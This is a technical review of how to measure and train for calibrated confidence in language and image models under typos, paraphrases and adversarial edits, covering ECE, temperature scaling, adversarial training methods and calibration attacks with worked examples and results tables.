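# Training language models to keep calibrated confidence when their inputs are perturbed

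## Calibration, confidence and perturbed inputs

A language model can attach a probability, called its confidence, to each answer it gives. The model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Software uses these probabilities to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person. Developers usually check calibration on clean data, meaning unaltered inputs like those in the model's training data. Real inputs contain typos, odd phrasings and irrelevant passages, and some people edit inputs on purpose to make a model fail. A model that is calibrated on clean data may be far too confident on such inputs. Researchers have proposed several training methods to prevent this, but much of the evidence for them comes from image classifiers and small text classifiers,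 not from large language models.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition formally. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer and $\hat{P}$ its confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

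Brom (2026) points out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of answers. One wrong answer at 80% confidence is not evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model should get a fifth of such answers wrong.

A finite test set seldom contains many answers at exactly the same confidence, so the usual measure pools neighbouring ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into $M$ confidence bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the size of the bin:

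$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60%, of which 26 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The model is overconfident at the 90% level and underconfident at the 60% level, but ECE doesn't show the direction of either error because it uses absolute values. ECE also depends on where the bins fall and, as Brom notes, is too high when bins hold few answers.

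The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, coded 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and the score is "strictly proper", which means that only the true probability earns the best expected score. (Some papers, Brom's among them, sum the squared error over every answer option. That gives larger numbers, so Brier scores from two papers may not be on the same scale.)

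AUROC measures something different, namely how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 means sorting no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them could ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC.

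The reverse failure is also possible, which is why any method judged on ECE alone deserves distrust. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question had a difficulty $d$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer was right with probability $1-d$. A predictor that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, because half of all the answers were right. But its AUROC was 0.50, so it was useless for deciding which answers to trust. The Brier score does distinguish this predictor from a better one that reported $1-d$, with 0.25 for the first and 0.17 for the second (the average of $d(1-d)$ is one sixth). The better predictor reached an AUROC of 0.83 even though it used only the question's difficulty and not the answer itself.

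### Two ways to read a model's confidence

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens (the words and word fragments it writes) or to the classes it chooses among. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "85%" or "fairly certain". The two can differ widely for the same answer, and studies have reached opposite conclusions about which is better calibrated.

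Part of the reason is how researchers measure them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested all 20 combinations of five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and varied only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. Average token-probability confidence was 0.149 when that text was just the question, and 0.732 when it was the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

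That change was large enough to alter the comparison. The ECEs of stated confidence and token probabilities differed by 0.304 on average under the bare question, and switching prompts changed that difference by 0.287. For AUROC, the difference was 0.145 and the change was 0.189. Token probabilities ranked answers worse than stated confidence under the bare question (0.568 against 0.702) but better under the original prompt (0.757). On each metric, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only reversals with statistical support. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction, and little came from where the answer began.

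Stated confidence has a weakness too, since it can depend on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang supplied answers to a set of trivia questions and asked the model to rate them. A correct answer in the dataset's main spelling received 0.114 more confidence than an equally correct alias, while a correct answer received only 0.056 more than another model's plausible wrong one. These weaknesses matter for work on perturbed inputs because rewording a prompt is itself a perturbation. If token-probability confidence changes when an experimenter rewords the prompt, the experimenter cannot conclude that the model has become more or less reliable, because the answer and its correctness may not have changed.

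Some products also report a "confidence" that is not a probability of being correct, so testing its calibration would have little meaning. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited five open decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of text. In the four models below 10 billion parameters, the confidence field was calculated with a fixed formula that measures how concentrated the probabilities are. In one medical triage case, the model gave its top option a probability of 0.896 but reported a confidence of 0.632.

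### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation family is a group of input changes made in the same way. The examples below all alter the question "Which river flows through the centre of Paris?" These changes are label-preserving, meaning that they leave the correct answer, the Seine, the same.

| Family | The altered question |
|---|---|
| Typos | Whihc river flows throuhg the centre of Paris? |
| Synonyms | Which river runs through the middle of Paris? |
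| Paraphrase | Paris lies on both banks of a river. What is the river's name? |
| Reformatting | QUESTION >> WHICH RIVER FLOWS THROUGH THE CENTRE OF PARIS |
| Distractors | The Thames flows through London, and the Tiber through Rome. Which river flows through the centre of Paris? |
| Adversarial edits | Which river fIows through the centre of Pari? |

An adversarial edit may look no different from an ordinary typo or synonym, but it is chosen to do damage. A program tries many small changes to an input and keeps the one that most degrades the model's performance on that input, for instance by raising the model's loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce). A single random typo, by contrast, is usually harmless.

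Input edits need care to keep the label intact. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, built a French test set by dropping apostrophes and accents and replacing letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. Dropping an accent can turn *où* ("where") into *ou* ("or"), or *sûr* ("sure") into *sur* ("on"), so they excluded such words from the edits. They also protected numbers and had three human annotators review a sample of the results.

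Perturbations within the same family can also differ greatly in severity. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which does not write strictly from left to right, on school mathematics problems containing either misspellings taken from human writing or artificially swapped letters. Both altered a similar share of words. The model solved 76.5% of the problems with human typos, which left every number legible, but only 37% with swapped letters. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, with AUROC falling from 0.666 on clean text to 0.633 with human typos and 0.575 with swapped letters.

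### How typos open a gap

A model that gives every answer at 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time on clean text has no gap between confidence and accuracy. If typos cut its accuracy to 70% but its confidence only falls to 88%, the gap is 18 points. Anyone relying on that confidence would expect 12 errors in 100 answers and get 30.

The Brier score splits this damage into lost accuracy and miscalibration. The score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 on clean text and 0.7 × 0.12² + 0.3 × 0.88² ≈ 0.242 on the text with typos. If confidence had dropped to 70%, the score would still have been 0.21, so most of the increase comes from lost accuracy and only about 0.03 (the square of 0.18) from miscalibration. Training can close the gap between confidence and accuracy by making the model right more often on misspelt text or by making it less confident there.

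The figures in this example are invented, but accuracy losses are common. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), the Qwen models' scores on a reading-comprehension test fell from above 50 to around 45 at a typo rate of 10%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which mainly studies image models, summarises an earlier large comparison that found accuracy and calibration both get worse as test data differ more from the training data.

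### Temperature scaling and its limits

The standard repair for miscalibration involves no retraining. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each option $k$, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all of them by one number $T$ before that step, so that the corrected confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more equal and lowers confidence, a $T$ below 1 does the opposite, and $T = 1$ changes nothing. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the correct answers in a held-out dataset most probable. Since dividing the logits by a positive $T$ never changes which one is largest, the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

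Temperature scaling works well for such a simple method. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53% to 1.26% on a 110-layer image classifier, and from 8.02% to 4.11% on a classifier of news articles. But the method relies on their assumption that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. The corrected confidence depends only on the logits, so if a clean question and a misspelt one produce the same logits, they get the same confidence, even if answers to misspelt questions are wrong three times as often.

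Temperature scaling can therefore move the 18-point gap from perturbed text to clean text without removing it. If the model in the example above chooses between two options, lowering its confidence on perturbed text from 88% to 70% takes a temperature of about 2.35. The same temperature lowers its confidence on clean text from 90% to 72%, which makes it 18 points underconfident on inputs where it was well calibrated.

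Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found a mismatch of this kind in BERT, a small, older language model. The best temperature was 0.99 on SWAG, a test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a sentence, and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, a harder test of the same form. With the SWAG temperature, ECE was 0.85 on SWAG and 12.83 on HellaSWAG, where it was marginally worse than with no correction. HellaSWAG is a different dataset, not a perturbed copy of SWAG, so this is a larger change than a few typos. But changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Kim and Kang fitted correction curves, which are more flexible than a single temperature, to token probabilities read under one prompt and applied them to the same answers under another. The Brier score was 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a curve fitted under the second prompt.

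There is good evidence that temperatures fitted on clean text still improve calibration under mild perturbations. Yu and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean French text for six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, and these lowered ECE on altered text for every model at both levels of severity. Under the heavier edits, ECE fell from 6.02% to 2.57% for Qwen3-14B and from 24.19% to 5.55% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3. The edits reduced accuracy by less than two points on average, so most of the calibration error was probably already present on clean text, and a temperature can correct that kind of error. But the average concealed a larger drop among Qwen3-14B's answers at about 46% confidence, which before any correction were right 50.9% of the time on clean text and 33.6% of the time under the heavier edits. A single temperature cannot correct this drop without worsening calibration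 on clean text. Such local failures matter to software that acts on a confidence threshold, and Brom found that ordinary typing noise breaks an accuracy guarantee attached to a threshold set on clean text.

### What divides the training methods

Training can in principle change how the model responds to each input, which a temperature cannot do. The proposed methods differ on whether confidence should stay the same or fall when an input changes. Xia and colleagues hold that it should stay the same when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning and answer do not. But in the typo example accuracy fell by 20 points, so confidence that matched accuracy before the typos and then stayed the same would be 20 points too high.

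Another question is how much these methods worsen performance on clean data. Most inputs to most systems are unaltered, and a method that fixes calibration on misspelt questions may lower accuracy on ordinary ones or leave the model underconfident in its correct answers.

The last dispute is whether training a model to handle one kind of perturbation also protects it against kinds the developers did not foresee. A model trained on typos may have learned nothing about distractors or paraphrases. An average over families of perturbations can hide this, which is a reason to also report the worst-family error, the largest calibration error in any one family tested.

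## The view that robust training also improves calibration

In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs altered to maximize its loss. Researchers developed the method to keep models accurate under attack, and its objective doesn't include calibration, but some argue that it improves calibration anyway. They reason that if a model gets more altered inputs right without becoming more confident, the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrinks. They also cite a finding that ordinary models tend to be most overconfident on inputs where a tiny change can flip the answer. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from image classifiers.

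### Training on the worst small change

Let $x$ be an input with correct answer $y$, $f_\theta$ a model with parameters $\theta$, $L$ its loss, and $\delta$ a change to the input of size at most $\epsilon$. Adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximization looks for the change that hurts the current model most. The outer minimization then adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the changed input. Neither problem has an exact solution for a neural network, so training alternates between approximate ones. The usual way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient $g$, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest, takes a step of size $\alpha$ that way, and shrinks the result if it exceeds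 the limit:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Bigl(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Bigr).$$

Changing inputs in small steps suits images, because a pixel can become very slightly brighter. Words don't allow such small steps, as no word is a hundredth of the way from "river" to "stream". A program could try many word substitutions instead, but that is slow. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that it is also risky, because without human checks it is unclear whether a substitution has left the correct answer unchanged.

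Their method, FreeLB, therefore alters embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and word fragments inside a language model. These can change by any amount. FreeLB also makes better use of the search for $\delta$. Ordinary PGD training takes $K$ steps and updates the model only on the final perturbation. FreeLB updates it on the average over all the steps,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal{I}_t} L\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\bigr)\Bigr],$$

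where $X$ is the embedded text and $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the region that the search can reach by step $t$. The model thus learns from $K$ versions of each text for about the price of one PGD version. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of a BERT model from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative, from 88.5 to 88.8.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, took another route. They kept the ordinary loss on clean text and added a penalty on how far a small change in the embeddings can move the model's output:

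$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\bigr) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell_s\bigl(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),f_\theta(x_i)\bigr).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For classification, $\ell_s$ is the symmetrized KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that equals $\sum_k (P_k-Q_k)\log(P_k/Q_k)$. If a perturbation moves a two-class model's output from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, the penalty is about 0.27. (SMART has a second component, which stops the model from moving too far in any one update.)

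FreeLB and SMART affect confidence differently. FreeLB's loss includes the correct answer, so it rewards the model for giving that answer more probability under every perturbation. SMART's penalty compares the model's predictions on clean and perturbed text without using the correct answer, so a model that gives a wrong answer 90% probability on both incurs no penalty. SMART therefore keeps confidence steady under perturbation, but that confidence stays calibrated only if accuracy is steady too.

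Both methods do make models more accurate. Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared them on the same BERT model in *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*. The average score on GLUE's development data was 81.5 with ordinary training, 83.5 with FreeLB and 83.7 with a SMART-type penalty. The gains were much larger on MedNLI, a test of inference from clinical notes, for models trained only on general text. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 56.8% with FreeLB and 58.1% with the penalty. If the model was overconfident on the clinical text and its confidence didn't change, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have shrunk by about 14 or 15 points. But they compared only accuracy, so confidence may have risen just as much.

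### Easily attacked images and overconfidence

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) provide the other half of the argument in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. They took ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each test image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the classifier's answer. They then ranked the images by the size of that perturbation and divided them into ten equal groups.

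Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group on all three datasets. The excess was close to zero for the images that were hardest to attack and generally grew as attacks became easier. The most easily attacked tenth of ImageNet was an exception, with fairly good calibration, which Qin and colleagues tentatively attribute to more training data and less overfitting. Their explanation for the general trend is that if a tiny change can flip the answer, the image lies close to the boundary between two answers, where ordinary networks are often confident even though they should be unsure.

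Qin and colleagues built a training method on this, called adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing (AR-AdaLS). Label smoothing trains a model towards a target below 100% for the correct class. AR-AdaLS sets a separate target $\tilde{p}_r$ for each of ten groups of training images, ranked by how easy they are to attack. After each pass through the training data it compares confidence with accuracy in the matching group of held-out images and moves the target:

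$$\tilde{p}_r \leftarrow \tilde{p}_r - \alpha\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r).$$

Suppose a group has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70. With a step size of 0.1, its target falls by 0.02 and keeps falling until confidence and accuracy match. The table shows the resulting ECE as a percentage. The corrupted versions of the datasets contain noise, blur, simulated weather and similar damage.

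| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| One adaptive target for all images | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The comparison between one target and ten matters most because it isolates the effect of knowing which images are easy to attack. That knowledge lowered ECE in all four columns, and most on corrupted CIFAR-10. On corrupted CIFAR-100, AR-AdaLS had an ECE of 14.2%, against 18.2% for ordinary training and 14.0% for ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. Only a more compute-intensive version, which repeated the attacks throughout training, did better than temperature scaling, at 13.2%.

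None of this shows that adversarial training improves calibration, because AR-AdaLS uses attacks only to sort the images and then trains on clean ones. Qin and colleagues also tested one method that trains on attacked images, giving them less confident labels. Its ECE was 2.37% on CIFAR-10, barely better than ordinary training, and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, which was worse.

### Robust image models compared with ordinary ones

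Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) tested the claim more directly in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They compared 71 adversarially trained image models from a public leaderboard with normally trained models of the same architectures. They measured confidence on clean images and on images attacked with either PGD or Squares. Squares makes random changes to an image until the model's answer flips, without using the model's gradients.

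The robust models were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images. But Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as a model's average confidence in its wrong answers, which a model can lower by being less confident in all its answers. Two of the robust architectures did roughly this, with low confidence in their right answers and comparatively high confidence in their wrong ones. Their ordinarily trained counterparts showed the same pattern, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust models are not always better calibrated than ordinary ones, especially on clean data.

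Its ECE figures look more favourable, but they aren't comparable with those in other papers. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary models averaged 0.67 on clean images and the robust ones 0.19, with similar differences under both attacks. An ECE of 0.67 is implausible for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Qin and colleagues measured about 0.025 for theirs, and if a network is right more than nine times in ten and nearly always confident, its confidence and accuracy can't differ by 67 points on average. The formula that Grabinski and colleagues give has a setting that gives large gaps more weight, which might explain the number.

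Some of the robust models in these pairs were also trained on extra data, which none of the ordinary models had, so part of the difference in confidence could come from the data rather than from adversarial training.

The results on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones are easier to interpret. Under PGD, the confidence of robust models still separated the two, while ordinary models were often more confident when wrong. Grabinski and colleagues concluded that both kinds of model separated right from wrong about equally well on clean images, common corruptions and the Squares attack. They suspect that the robust models had overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used to train them.

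*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) provides better evidence in the case of ordinary image corruption. On corrupted CIFAR-10, adversarial training substantially lowered ECE both before and after temperature scaling, and ECE tended to fall further as the perturbations used in training grew. The better of two variants reached an ECE of 10.5% before temperature scaling and 5.8% after. So, at least on this dataset, adversarial training provided a benefit that temperature scaling alone could not.

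It is less clear that robust training should also improve calibration for text. A network that cannot classify every perturbed training image correctly can reduce its loss by lowering its confidence, because the usual training loss, like the Brier score, is lowest on average when probabilities match frequencies. Large perturbations put image models in that position. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, whereas language models tend to become more accurate with adversarial training. SMART limits its perturbations of the embeddings to 0.00001. If a text classifier still gets nearly all its perturbed training examples right, training on them should do little to lower its confidence. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that larger perturbations improved calibration in images.

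### When miscalibration looks like robustness

A more serious objection is that very poor calibration can make a model appear robust. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with small text classifiers. Its main experiments used DeBERTa, a relative of BERT with about 110 million parameters, to label film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative.

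They first gave a finished model either a very low temperature, which pushed its confidence to nearly 100% without changing its answers, or a very high one, which pushed it to nearly 50%, the minimum for two classes. They also trained models with several adversarial methods, including PGD on embeddings. ASCC restricts the altered embeddings to blends of synonyms, which keeps them closer to changes a real attacker could make. DDi-AT finds several perturbations for each text and combines their gradients into one update. The figures below are percentages, and the attack, PWWS, replaces words.

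| Model | Accuracy, clean | Confidence, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Confidence, attacked | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96 | 97.08 | 20.42 | 86.04 | 48.82 |
| PGD training | 88.24 | 97.56 | 26.70 | 87.25 | – |
| ASCC training | 87.77 | 97.50 | 23.50 | 86.99 | – |
| Confidence forced down | 88.96 | 50.00 | 25.17 | 50.00 | 38.96 |
| Confidence forced up | 88.96 | 99.98 | 59.29 | 99.95 | 51.31 |
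| DDi-AT training | 87.90 | 99.97 | 61.07 | 99.91 | 52.41 |

The model whose confidence was forced up kept 59% accuracy under attack, almost three times the ordinary model's, although the two models give the same answer to every input. DDi-AT did slightly better. A developer who looked only at accuracy under attack would conclude that DDi-AT was very successful.

The ECE column needs caution because most of its values fit neither the clean nor the attacked text. ECE cannot exceed the error rate plus the average distance of confidence from 100%. For the ordinary model on clean text, that limit is about 14 points (11.0 + 2.9), far below the reported 48.82. ECE also cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, which for the same model on attacked text is about 66 points, above the reported value. The reported values for the ordinary, forced-up and DDi-AT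 models are all close to their clean confidence minus 48 points. This would happen if accuracy were near chance, as it would be if someone had paired the answers with the wrong labels. The forced-down model is an exception because Raina and colleagues calculated its ECE by hand as clean accuracy minus 50%.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is a safer measure. On clean text, the ordinary model was overconfident by 8 points, the forced-up model by 11 and DDi-AT by 12. On attacked text the order reversed, and the gaps were 66 points for the ordinary model, 41 for the forced-up model and 39 for DDi-AT. By this measure, the two most extreme models, the forced-up model and DDi-AT, were better calibrated under attack than the ordinary model.

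### Why the attack fails, and how to repair it

To choose among edits, an attack on text needs to see the probability of the correct answer move. For two classes, the probability depends on the gap between their logits, $z$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

At a gap of 2, the probability is 0.88 and the slope is 0.105. An edit that narrows the gap to 1.5 lowers the probability to 0.82, so the attacker can see that the edit was useful. A temperature of 0.1 multiplies every gap by ten, so the gap of 2 becomes 20 and the slope falls to about 2 in a billion. The same edit now narrows the gap from 20 to 15, but the probability changes by only about 0.0000003. The model is exactly as close to changing its answer as it was without the scaling, but the attacker can hardly tell a helpful edit from a useless one. A very high temperature has a similar effect, because it shrinks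 every gap towards zero and leaves all the probabilities very close to 50%.

An attacker can undo this with temperature scaling. Raina and colleagues fitted a temperature on labelled held-out reviews, ran the attack on a copy of the model with rescaled logits, and then gave the resulting texts to the original model. DDi-AT's accuracy fell from 61.07% to 23.08% under PWWS, and from 66.73% to 22.89% under DeepWordBug, an attack that edits characters. The ordinary model's accuracies were 20.42% and 20.11%, so nearly all of DDi-AT's advantage disappeared. DDi-AT still correctly classified 50% of the PWWS texts that had fooled the ordinary model, so reusing those texts would have missed most of the problem.

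Standard temperature fitting didn't work on the model whose confidence had been forced down. Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature that made the attack most damaging, which lowered the model's accuracy under PWWS to 20.86%.

The repaired attack also reverses the calibration comparison. If DDi-AT remained about 99.9% confident on the new texts, as it had on both the clean texts and those from the original attack, it would be overconfident by about 77 percentage points, compared with 66 for the ordinary model. DDi-AT had appeared better calibrated under the original attack because that attack failed to find texts the model gets wrong.

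DDi-AT's extreme confidence came from rescaling the gradient of every update to the same length, not from adversarial training as such. When Raina and colleagues removed the rescaling, average confidence on clean text fell from 99.97% to 96.98%, about the same as with ordinary training. Adding it to ordinary training raised confidence to 99.96%. A likely reason is that gradients normally shrink as a model becomes more confident in its training answers, while rescaled gradients keep pushing the logits apart. DDi-AT also gained some real robustness when training used seven PGD steps instead of three to search for perturbations, reaching about 31% accuracy under the repaired PWWS attack.

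This weakens one argument for robust training, because accuracy under a standard attack cannot be used as indirect evidence of good calibration. It affects the image studies less, where the robust models were usually less confident than the ordinary ones and their confidence was seldom close to either extreme.

### Raising the temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also proposed a way to get a similar effect that an attacker cannot remove by rescaling. They divided the logits by a high temperature, often 200, during training. At a temperature of 200, a model needs a gap of 400 between its logits to reach a training probability of 0.88, so it learns to push the classes much further apart. This is meant to make a small edit less likely to move a text across the decision boundary.

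The gains persisted under the repaired attack. Without any adversarial training, a training temperature of 200 raised accuracy from 21.36% to 31.49% under PWWS and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug. It also raised FreeLB's accuracy from 24.55% to 29.96% under PWWS. Clean accuracy fell by about a percentage point without adversarial training and by less than a point with FreeLB.

Training at a high temperature makes a model's answers less fragile, but it does not fix poor calibration. If the logit gaps are in the hundreds, the model gives almost all the probability to one answer on every input once the temperature is returned to 1. Its developer therefore has to apply temperature scaling before using the probabilities, and a temperature fitted on clean text can leave them miscalibrated on perturbed text.

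### The missing measurements for language models

A search found no ECE figures for language models trained with FreeLB or SMART, although some may exist. The closest substitutes are the PGD and ASCC rows in the table from Raina and colleagues, since both methods perturb embeddings and neither used the gradient rescaling that produced extreme confidence. On clean text the two models were 9 to 10 points overconfident, compared with 8 for the ordinary model, but results varied enough between training runs that this difference may be noise. On attacked text they were 61 and 63 points overconfident, compared with 66. This improvement is far too small to make their confidence usable, and it came from higher accuracy, because their average confidence was slightly higher than the ordinary model's. These results cover only one small dataset and one attack.

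*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the same gap on theoretical grounds, noting that adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss but "does not explicitly enforce calibration under perturbation". Other recent work on text has mostly tried to improve task scores with less computation. Chen, Lv and Su (2025), in *RanAT4BIE*, trained a biomedical language model to extract names and relations from text, and skipped the adversarial step on randomly chosen batches to save computing time. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on formal logic, used FreeLB on a small model and got a ranking score of 57.53, the same as with a simpler consistency penalty. When the team moved to a larger model, it dropped FreeLB because of the extra training time.

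## The view that the adversary must target confidence

Developers usually judge adversarial training by how many answers stay correct under attack, but an attacker may want to change the model's confidence instead. Suppose a hospital's software sends a scan to a doctor whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. An attacker could lower the confidence on every scan, which would overload the doctors, or raise it on misread scans, which would keep doctors from seeing the errors. Neither attack would change the model's accuracy. Some researchers therefore argue that the adversary (the program that picks the perturbations during training) should look for the changes that damage calibration most. The results for this kind of training come from image classifiers, and the main study of language models tested only defences that involve no training.

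### Attacks that leave the answer alone

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, consider four goals for such an attacker. The model could become underconfident, overconfident or as badly calibrated as possible, or its confidence could become random. The worst possible calibration gives every wrong answer a confidence of 100% and every right answer the lowest confidence that a top answer can have, which is $1/K$ with $K$ classes. A model with accuracy $q$ would then have

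$$\text{ECE} = q\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q) = 1-\tfrac{q}{K}.$$

With 100 classes and 88% accuracy, that is an ECE of 99%. Their attacks did not get that far, but they raised the ECE of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 88% accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 5.2% to 60.6% without changing its answers. Making the same model overconfident raised its ECE to only 12.4%. Confidence can't go above 100%, so a model that is wrong 12% of the time can be overconfident by at most about 12 points on average.

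These attacks are also harder to detect. One detector distinguished clean images from those altered by an ordinary attack with an AUROC of 0.90, but its AUROC was only 0.54, barely above chance, when the attack lowered confidence without changing the answer.

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary adversarial training prevents this kind of damage, using four attacks that raise or lower confidence without changing the answer. The table gives ECE as a percentage on clean images and under the most damaging attack.

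| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.70 | 47.23 | 3.06 | 18.79 |
| Adversarial | 9.03 | 13.54 | 20.69 | 25.59 |

Emde and colleagues conclude, correctly, that adversarial training only partly solves the problem, but the attacks added less than 5 points of ECE to the adversarially trained models, compared with 44 and 16 points for the ordinary ones. Most of the adversarially trained models' error was there before any attack. They were probably underconfident, because an attack that raised their confidence improved their calibration, reducing ECE from 9.03% to 0.91% on ImageNet.

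Ordinary adversarial training protects confidence as well as answers because its adversary tries to raise a loss that depends on confidence. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Lowering the confidence of a right answer raises this loss, and raising the confidence of a wrong one usually does too, because it takes probability away from the correct class. An ordinary adversary, which keeps trying to raise the loss even after the answer changes, therefore already searches for much of the same damage as a calibration attacker.

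### Defences for image classifiers

Obadinma and colleagues tested a range of defences against the most damaging of their attacks, the one that aims for the worst possible calibration. They measured ECE and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error (KS), which needs no bins. KS sorts the answers from least to most confident, keeps a running total of the differences between outcome $o$ and confidence $c$, and takes the largest value that the total reaches in either direction:

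$$\text{KS} = \max_{k}\;\frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(o_{(i)}-c_{(i)}\bigr)\right|.$$

They designed two of the defences themselves. Calibration attack adversarial training (CAAT) works like PGD training, but it trains the model only on images altered to raise or lower its confidence without changing its answer. Compression scaling, which involves no training, divides the range of confidence into bins and maps each bin to a higher, narrower range. For instance, if it maps 40–50% to 90–92%, a confidence of 45% becomes 91%. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, as percentages.

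| Defence | Accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, attacked | KS, clean | KS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 5.2 | 60.6 | 3.5 | 49.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0 | 3.4 | 64.3 | 0.7 | 53.0 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0 | 3.5 | 43.1 | 2.2 | 27.9 |
| CAAT | 84.2 | 4.8 | 50.4 | 3.6 | 44.0 |
| AAA | 88.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 1.1 | 12.3 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0 | 5.1 | 21.8 | 4.1 | 14.5 |

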